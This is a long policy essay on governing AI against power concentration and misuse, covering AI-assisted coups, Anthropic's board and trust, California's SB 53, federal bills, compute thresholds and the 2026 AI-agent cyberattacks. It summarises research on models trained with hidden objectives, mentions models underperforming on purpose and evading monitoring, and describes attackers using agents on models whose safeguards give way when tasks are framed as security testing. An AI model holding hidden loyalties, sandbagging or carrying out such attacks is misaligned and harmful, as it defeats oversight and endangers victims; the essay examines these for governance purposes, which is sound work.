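In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, published in January 2024, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl described a similar pair of dangers, which they call collapse and singularity. Collapse could come from AI that spreads deception, and information without its context, on a scale that democracy cannot withstand. The Journal of Democracy, which published the essay, summarises this danger as the loss of democratic control over key state functions. Singularity usually refers to runaway technological progress, but Allen and Weyl use it to mean corporate or government power that voters cannot hold to account. They trace it to the enormous cost of building the models and the race to build them first.

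Collapse is a broader danger than misuse by small actors. A terrorist's virus might cause it, but so might millions of fake letters that leave a regulator unable to tell what real people want.

The journal's summary says that avoiding the two perils will require new ways of governing. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), which Allen wrote with other co-authors, gives more detail and calls for large investments in public goods, government personnel and democracy itself. In a later interview, *Prof. Allen* (European Center for Populism Studies), she argues that AI should strengthen human judgement instead of replacing it. Her remedies fill a gap in *The Digital Gorilla*, which proposes legal powers for overseers but has much less on how they would acquire the skills to use them, such as the ability to understand a subpoenaed training log.

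Without capable overseers, checks can formally remain in place after they stop working. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, warn that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the facade of democracy is left.

### Checks against an AI-assisted coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, addresses a faster loss of democracy. It describes three ways AI could let somebody seize power without many human helpers, and proposes checks on each.

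| Route to a coup | Proposed checks | How the checks could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems replace soldiers and officials and openly obey one leader | Models that refuse to help with a coup, and military AI from several suppliers | The leader has the models retrained |
| Somebody gives AI systems a hidden loyalty | Audits of the models and strong security around their training | Auditors see too little, or everyone builds on the same model |
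| A few people have the only access to the strongest AI | Shared access, and disclosure of what models can do and how developers use computing power | The developer keeps its best model secret |

Some evidence suggests that audits can find what a developer has hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. The study tested only one model, with the unusual goal of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and the researchers had not trained it to resist a skilled investigation. Still, the result suggests that a law requiring "independent audits" would achieve little unless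 the auditors could see the weights and the training data.

Rules on what AI may do for officials would appear in both government contracts and the instructions that developers train their models to follow. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that government AI should not serve partisan interests and that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, a model in an interior ministry could help plan election security but would refuse to draw up a list of opposition lawyers to arrest.

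Such rules also risk delaying the arrest of people who really are plotting a coup, if a model refuses too readily. The safest version would let the model decline and report the request but not act to stop the official, so that people could still do the work themselves if the model was wrong.

Shared access is meant to keep one part of the state from gaining a decisive advantage over the rest. If only the president's staff have the best model for planning and cyber operations, legislators and judges may not understand what is happening until it is too late. With access to the same model, legislative staff could search a long bill for hidden powers, and a court could check an agency's technical claims.

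Giving a legislature access to an AI model need not help criminals much. Unlike Bengio's laboratories, a legislature does not need its own copy of the weights, and it can use the model over a secure connection with the biology filters still on. But whoever runs the computers could read the legislature's questions or cut off its access, so the executive branch should not host the service.

All these checks work better if insiders can report suspected abuses. An engineer might notice unexplained training data, or learn that an executive has a private copy of a model without its safeguards. Whistleblowers should be able to report to a body outside both the company and the executive branch, since either could be responsible. California's SB 53 is among the first laws to protect such reports.

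### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes how it has tried to build checks into its own governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

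Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9% of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is divided in the same proportions as the public vote. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

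The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the founders can fill three, but the trust's majority may not hold in a dispute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, one particular seat among the trust's four is subject to a challenge. If the trust names somebody to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of employees. So in an open dispute the trust and the founders can each be sure of only three seats, and the employees may decide who has the majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee.

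The trust was not using its full power when the company filed. One board seat was empty, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) identifies it as one of the trust's seats. That left the trust with three of the six serving directors. Under the charter in force earlier that month, the chief executive broke any tie.

| Abuse | Who could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investors demand a dangerous release | The founders and the trust's directors | They may also want the revenue |
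| The chief executive misuses a model | The board, by dismissing him | The directors may never find out |
| The founders abuse their power together | The trust's directors, with the employees' support | The employees may side with the founders |
| The trustees abuse their power | The nominating committee and the employees | They can contest only one of the trust's four seats |
| A government takes control of the models | Perhaps a court | Nobody in the company can overrule the state |

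The structure is strongest against investors, which also helps against misuse by small actors, because shareholders cannot vote out directors for spending money on biology filters. It is much weaker against a secret project inside the company. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They could ask for an audit, but they would not learn what happens in a training run just by sitting on the committee.

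The trustees' expertise raises a similar doubt. The four serving in October were a global health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. These trustees may be well suited to spotting an abuse of power, but they would need technical help to recognise a hidden loyalty.

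It is also unclear who checks the trustees. According to loops, they serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and operate under an agreement that is not public. Supreme court judges are also hard to remove, but elected politicians usually appoint them, and anyone can read the law that gives them their powers. In the terms of *The Digital Gorilla*, the trust is a check inside one Enterprise, and neither the People nor the State has a vote in it.

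*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a formal check failed at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Anthropic has reduced investors' influence but written employees' influence into its rules. Employees' influence would be a valuable protection if the founders ordered something plainly wrong, but a poor one if the trust wanted to delay a profitable model, because many employees own shares and would lose money.

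### Checks that slow the defence

One objection to dividing power is that it slows the response to attacks. Suppose attackers with a stolen model break into 200 organisations a day, and the government needs approval from a regulator, a court and a legislative committee before it can shut down the servers they are using. If each takes two days and they decide one after another, the attackers reach another 1,200 organisations first. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this problem "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They propose a small centre with strong authority, along with local bodies that can act at the speed of software, though such a centre is also easier to capture.

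It would be better for the regulator's shutdown order to take effect immediately and for the others to review it within the same six days. If the order was a mistake, innocent users would lose six days of service. This works only for actions that officials can reverse. Nobody can undo a drone strike or restore people's privacy after an agency has read their messages, so those actions should need joint authorisation beforehand, even in an emergency.

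Most checks against coups do not slow the defence against misuse. An audit of a model for hidden loyalties takes place before anyone uses it, and a rule against helping to arrest political opponents does not delay a company in blocking a criminal's account.

### Courts and legislatures that are slower than AI

A court may take months to hear a case, and an AI system could carry out thousands of orders in that time. Even a seven-day sunset clause would be too slow to stop a coup that takes one night. Drago and Laine want to use AI to speed up courts and legislatures. This would help with ordinary disputes, but judges who had to decide in minutes would depend heavily on whatever system advised them.

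Davidson responds that as much as possible should be settled in advance. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he suggests that when people hand work over to AI, they should choose systems that follow the law and the organisation's rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, rather than systems that simply follow the commands of a president or chief executive. These systems would then already be maintaining a balance of power by the time events moved very fast. They would partly replace the soldiers, clerks and whistleblowers who used to be able to refuse orders or expose wrongdoing.

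This is the most promising answer to the problem of speed, but an instruction to follow the law is hard to apply when the law is in dispute. If a president declares an emergency and the legislature says the declaration is invalid, a model must choose which of them to follow before any court has ruled. One reasonable default would be to continue routine services and refuse any new use of force until the court decides. An attacker could exploit that delay, so the army would still need some human units that can respond without AI.

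The leader could also order engineers to retrain the models to obey him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the AI systems that help with training to refuse such work, but that fails if the engineers can do it without them. Several parties would therefore have to approve any change to a model that the government uses for policing or defence. The developer, an outside auditor and a court could each hold one of three digital keys, and the computers would reject an update without all three. The court would only have to confirm that the auditor had examined the new version and that no one had changed it since, so it would not have to understand the training.

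## California's SB 53 and the federal bills of 2026

American AI safety laws deal mostly with accidents and misuse, and no American law yet requires three keys to change a model that the police or the army use. The best known of the safety laws is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own versions, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Congress is considering three stronger proposals.

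*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. AI companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the supporting evidence. Officials then check the companies' claims.

### Whom SB 53 covers and what they owe

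California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. The law places more duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| Provision | Who must comply | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
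| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Misuse and loss of control |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must include their risk assessments | Misuse and loss of control |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Loss of control, and to a small extent power concentration |
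| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Misuse and loss of control |
| Refrain from punishing staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers; large ones must also offer an anonymous channel | Both dangers, in part |
| Plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster | The state | Power concentration |

A framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company can write a weak framework. The attorney general can then sue it only for breaking its own promises, hiding an incident or misleading the public.

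The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. The law therefore depends much more on publicity than on fines. Publicity puts some pressure on companies because customers, journalists and investors can compare a company's behaviour with its framework, but companies may redact trade secrets and security details.

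### A coup would not count as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

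This definition fits the biological attack that Amodei fears, but it fits computer crime less well because a gang that directs a model through a cyberattack is providing the human oversight. An early version of the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have covered such attacks by adding cyber weapons to the list.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer whose frontier model weights are stolen has to tell the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, although an earlier report could help others prepare before anyone gets hurt. Obernolte's text would have required developers to report the theft itself.

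SB 53 barely addresses power concentration. A president who used AI to identify and arrest opponents might not injure 50 people, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A model deceiving its developer counts as an incident if the deception makes a catastrophe much more likely. But if a chief executive ordered engineers to train a hidden loyalty into a model, the company could argue that the model was doing what its developer wanted.

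The whistleblower provisions have a similar gap. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they apply to reports of catastrophic risk or violations of the act. An engineer on another team who found a secret copy of a model without safeguards would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal acts, and keeping the copy might not be illegal.

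The summaries of internal risks may be the law's most useful check on a powerful company, because they give an outside agency, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, some idea of what the company is doing with models it has not released. If the legislature added coups and hidden loyalties to the definition of catastrophic risk, companies would have to assess those dangers too, and the law would protect more employees' reports.

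### CalCompute has a plan but perhaps no money

CalCompute is the only part of SB 53 that would directly give more people the means to develop AI. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes it as a public cloud platform meant to expand safe and equitable AI research. Universities and small companies could use it to study and train models without renting everything from a few large cloud companies.

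The act provided no money for CalCompute. The CalCompute section takes effect only once the legislature appropriates funds, and it is unclear whether the legislature has done so. Any initial funding would pay for a consortium to design the platform and estimate its cost. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. The legislature would then have to appropriate much more for the computers.

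California is unlikely to buy a cluster that could compete with those of the largest AI companies, since a leading one costs billions of dollars. A much smaller one could still help academics test safeguards and look for hidden loyalties in open-weight models. CalCompute would need to check its users, as commercial cloud companies do, so that criminals could not use it to train models. Applicants it refused should be able to appeal.

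### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
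| Who may block a model | The government, through the Commerce Department | The government, by withholding approval for release | The commerce secretary |
| What developers owe | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | Independent evaluation and government approval before release | Government tests before internal use or release, compliance with federal safety standards, and liability for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties |
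| What restrains the regulator | It has no binding safety standards to impose, and outside organisations do the testing | Outside organisations do the testing | The sponsors promise due process and limit emergency powers to serious and immediate dangers |

According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's December revision drops that provision, and Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, is not formally a sponsor.

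The July text also shows how private verification might work. A verifier would need a federal licence, and to get one it would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But under the text, protection would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This leaves a great deal to opinion, and a verifier who thought AI would soon cure cancer could approve even very risky models.

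### Licences, orders and inspectors

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Its main advantage is that a dangerous model stays unreleased until somebody approves it. If officials can only issue blocking orders, they have to notice the danger in time, and an order that arrives a day after an open-weight model is released is nearly useless.

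However, an official can hurt a company under a licensing system by not acting on its application. If the regulator receives 30 models a year and can review only 20, somebody must decide which ten will wait, and the delay can ruin a small developer with only one model to sell. Blocking orders are easier to challenge because the government has to issue an order, which a court can examine. A licensing law could reduce this problem by requiring a decision with written reasons by a set deadline, which a judge could extend for a model that raises serious doubts.

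The SAFE AI Act draft goes further than requiring approval before release, which would not stop a company from using a dangerous model itself. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well. It would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could, in practice, ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban could stop one company from using its own models to build a lead that nobody else can close.

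It would also give the executive branch detailed knowledge of every leading developer and the power to stop any of them. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so the secretary's honesty would offer little protection against a dishonest president. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, promises "strong government oversight and due process". Unless a company could see the government's evidence and get a court hearing within days, a future president could repeat the order against Fable 5 with better legal authority. Evaluators could also send their findings to congressional committees and the secretary at the same time. More people would then know the secrets, but no single branch would control the information.

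The surviving state laws provide another check. If a federal regulator favoured one company, California could still demand that company's framework and incident reports. Large companies can afford to report to several regulators, but smaller ones would benefit if the states and the federal government accepted the same forms.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, though the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Some federal control therefore already exists, and a statute with deadlines, published reasons and appeals might limit officials more than the present arrangement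 does, even if it gave them new powers.

### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

All of SB 53's duties depend on the 10^26 threshold, but most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic had earlier said, in a note that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger.

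SB 53's threshold covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has become an important part of training. According to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure already includes this later work, so the models are below the threshold even when it is counted. The table shows how the rule would apply to some invented models.

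| Invented model | Original training | Later training | Total under SB 53 | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Same model with much more reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Two products built on one original model | 6 × 10^25, shared | 3 × 10^25 each | 9 × 10^25 each | Neither |
| Small model that learns from a much larger one's answers | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Probably not |

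The two products in the third row together took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the law counts each model separately. The last row is less certain because SB 53 does not expressly specify whether to count the computing the larger model used to produce the answers. If regulators left it out, a company could put most of its computing into one internal model and sell smaller models trained on its answers.

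Suppose a company tests the ordinary model in the first row and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. SB 53 would require nothing of the company, which would not have to issue a report when it released the model, cover the model in its published framework, or tell the state if somebody used it to kill people. The company could do all this voluntarily, and another law might apply after an attack. SB 53 also would not protect an employee who warned the attorney general about the virus, because its whistleblower protection covers catastrophic risks only from frontier models.

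The same company might still have to meet every requirement for a larger model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having been trained with more than 10^26 operations. So a company can publish a detailed framework for its largest models that omits a smaller one that is just as dangerous in biology.

### A number that goes out of date

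Better training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. The European Union already uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

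Lowering the threshold tenfold would help, but with sixfold annual gains the benefit would last only about 15 months, less than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. If Congress wrote a threshold into the bill today, it could be about 15 times too high for the same level of ability by the time most of the rules applied.

The July FRONTIER text had the opposite problem, because its threshold started at 10^26 and officials could raise it but not lower it. The text also required them to consider efficiency improvements, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold. If the revised bill still bars officials from lowering it, dangerous models could fall outside the law and officials would have no power to bring them back. SB 53 handles this somewhat better. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, though only the legislature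 can change them.

Counting operations also ignores how developers use them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models were almost equally good at predicting text after their original training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning and warns that limiting only the original training could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting both stages, but it counts an operation the same way whether it teaches a model virology or poetry.

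### Training without one large data centre

Buterin's chip lock and most plans to verify an AI treaty depend on large, visible data centres. In *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), Edward Kembery calls the assumption behind such plans the "Big Compute" paradigm. He expects smaller, decentralised and open models to become more common. These would be easier to modify and to train unnoticed. He therefore recommends more effort to control access, oversee decentralised computing and protect information, but acknowledges that these measures also have limits.

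In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation splits the work between several of its data centres. In decentralised training, a community contributes machines that no single organisation owns. New methods make both easier by reducing how often the machines have to exchange data.

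SB 53 can deal with distributed training fairly well. A company that trains one model with 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three sites has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, and it owes the same duties as if it had used a single site. But evasion would be hard to detect, because a developer could rent from several suppliers, none of which would see a run large enough to look suspicious, and report a lower total.

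Decentralised training is harder to regulate. If 20,000 volunteers train a model together, it is unclear which of them is the developer, and the project is unlikely to have $500 million of revenue. Without that revenue, it would not need a safety framework even if training used more than 10^26 operations. It might also be impossible to stop the training, since the other volunteers could continue if a court ordered some of them to quit.

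Such projects would need many machines to reach 10^26 operations, which offers some reassurance. If each volunteer's machine did 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, about 106,000 of them would have to run without a break for a year. INTELLECT-1, an early decentralised model from 2024, took only about 6 × 10^22 operations. But efficiency gains help volunteers as much as companies. After two years of sixfold annual gains, fewer than 3,000 of those machines could train, in a year, a model equal to one that takes 10^26 operations now, if they could exchange data fast enough.

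Opinions differ on how soon this matters. backslashN fears that computing outside any monitoring system may already be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that it depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, an equivalent model would still need 10^26, which is far beyond most groups. His numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. Even after controls on computing stop working for other capabilities, they can still delay those that need the most computing, which is why Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips remain useful.

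Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that decentralised training could also weaken the largest companies' hold on AI. A law that banned it to stop criminals would protect those companies. It would be better to require the organisers of a large public training run to test the model before distributing the final weights. They could not control every volunteer, but the people who write the software and publish the results can usually be identified.

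### Do thresholds protect small companies?

The high threshold exempts nearly all small developers. A university that trains a model with 10^23 operations has no duties under SB 53. A start-up that adapts somebody else's open-weight model does not become a frontier developer either, unless its own computing passes the threshold. The drawback for safety is that a criminal who strips the filters from an open-weight model also escapes the developer's duties, though Californian criminal law still applies.

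Fixed costs favour the largest of the covered companies. If writing the framework, running the tests and filing the reports cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. SB 53's costs are probably too small to affect which companies survive, since training the model costs far more. A six-month wait for a licence could harm competition much more, because a large company can sell its older models in the meantime, while a new one may have nothing to sell.

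SB 53's revenue test would also exempt a start-up that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing. The start-up could train a model well above 10^26 operations without publishing a safety framework or summarising its internal risks for the state. A secret project to seize power would have little reason to sell anything. Under the July FRONTIER text, a large developer had to have both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The start-up would meet the spending condition but still be exempt because it has no revenue. Requiring either condition instead of both would cover it without affecting many small businesses.

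### Testing the model or the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for rules that depend on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research. A company that spends billions usually has several models, internal tools and unpublished methods, and a regulator needs to understand all of them to spot a dangerous project. A developer cannot avoid these rules by keeping each model slightly below a threshold. But a small group that copies a dangerous capability cheaply would have no obligations under them.

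Kaplan wants to look at what finished models can do. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes testing models' capabilities and whether they can evade monitoring, and measuring how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access inside the laboratories. This is the most direct approach, but a developer cannot know whether a capability test covers its model until somebody has run it. Models may also underperform on purpose, and experts will disagree about how much help with a virus is too much.

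The table compares the approaches on four invented cases. It assumes that the 10^25 rule keeps SB 53's revenue test and that the spending rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion over three years.

| Case | SB 53 | Threshold of 10^25 | Spending rule | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's efficient frontier model, 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties if dangerous |
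| Rich start-up with no revenue, 2 × 10^26 operations | Limited duties | Limited duties | Full duties | Full duties if dangerous |
| Volunteers' open model, 10^24 operations, skilled in virology | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Full duties, if somebody tests it |
| Large company's weak model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Few duties |

No single criterion handles all four cases well. A law could use computing and spending to decide which developers must run a short set of standard tests, and use the results to decide what else they must do. Developers that spend heavily would also have to disclose their internal use of AI, even if each model seemed harmless, because power can come from running millions of copies of an ordinary model. A government laboratory could test small developers' models for free and examine any widely downloaded model, including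 the volunteers' model. If a model failed the biology tests, its developer would have to strengthen its biology safeguards or keep the weights private, but could still sell it for other work.

Officials would choose the tests, so they could still write one that a favoured company passes and its rival fails. Publishing the scoring rules and letting outside experts repeat the tests would make that harder. The details of the virus tests would have to stay secret, because a good test of knowledge about making a pathogen would also work fairly well as instructions for making one.

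## The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 as a test of the frameworks

Nobody can try out a virus test or a licensing law on a real biological attack before one happens. Computer crime offers some evidence about how the frameworks would perform, because attackers began using AI agents on a large scale in autumn 2026.

On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer-security agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the attackers used software designed for authorised test attacks, which has an AI model choose and carry out most of the steps. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described how little its users have to do. One attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told the AI agent to find a way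 in, without suggesting where to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database.

Artex is the best known of these programs. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the developer published Artex in July, and by August attackers were using it against banks, hospitals, power companies and governments. Some attackers went from choosing a target to controlling important accounts in under three hours. Artex has no AI model of its own, so each user connects it to one.

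The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, warned of wider campaigns since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers, or say how many attacks there were.

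### How much of the rise was due to AI?

Japan has the best numbers, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The table shows the reports of unauthorised access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
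|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about nine times the spring rate. But the counts are preliminary, and one attack can lead to several reports, since a company and its contractor may both report the same leak. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press article, describes an attack on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies through a single information service. If each company filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October.

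The regulator's table doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people with AI tools. The NCSC attributes the rise it reported to AI, but the published accounts of its statement give no figures. The firmest link between AI and particular attacks comes from the FBI's investigations. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in the requests it sends, although attackers can change that.

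Even there, the details are uncertain. The FBI's alert says one attack on a backup service gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the copy of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Japan has measured a large rise in reported breaches, and investigators have tied some attacks elsewhere to AI, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the rise AI caused.

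### Open models and resold accounts

The NCSC says attackers combined their tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's models without permission. Criminals were therefore able to use both openly released models and models with restricted access.

That doesn't make the two equally open to misuse. Artex works with Claude and GPT models, but analysts who examined copies controlled by attackers found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of noticeable safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. Price and safeguards probably drove some attackers away from the American models, but the evidence can't separate the two effects or show how many people gave up instead of switching to DeepSeek.

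Stricter identity checks would make resale harder. They would also give AI companies more records of who their customers are, and would do nothing about a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

### Old flaws and cheap attacks

The strongest evidence for defence is that the attackers mostly used weaknesses that organisations already knew how to fix. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's view that "nearly everything" it had seen was preventable with good security practice. The agents were also easy for defenders to notice, at least for now, because they made so many requests so quickly.

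AI changed the economics of these attacks more than their methods. Suppose a break-in succeeds at 2% of small companies and earns the attacker $20,000 when it does, or $400 per attempt on average. An attempt that takes $2,000 of a human hacker's time would lose money, but one made by an AI agent for $150 would be profitable. If the companies improved their security enough to cut the success rate to 0.5%, an attempt would earn only $100 on average, and using the agent would lose money too. Imperfect defences can therefore deter this kind of crime.

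Better models may soon weaken that conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, built a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the newer model's median cost per success was $168 and that the NCSC expects open models to reach a similar level during 2027.

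The test network had no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so a real company with people watching its systems should be harder to attack. But the network followed many recommended practices, so the NCSC's reassurance about the 2026 attacks may not hold for attacks in 2027.

AI is also harder to use in defence than in attack. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use it in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders' mistakes can do more harm. An attacker's agent can fail many times without much consequence, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records may hurt patients.

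### The cost of hurried repairs

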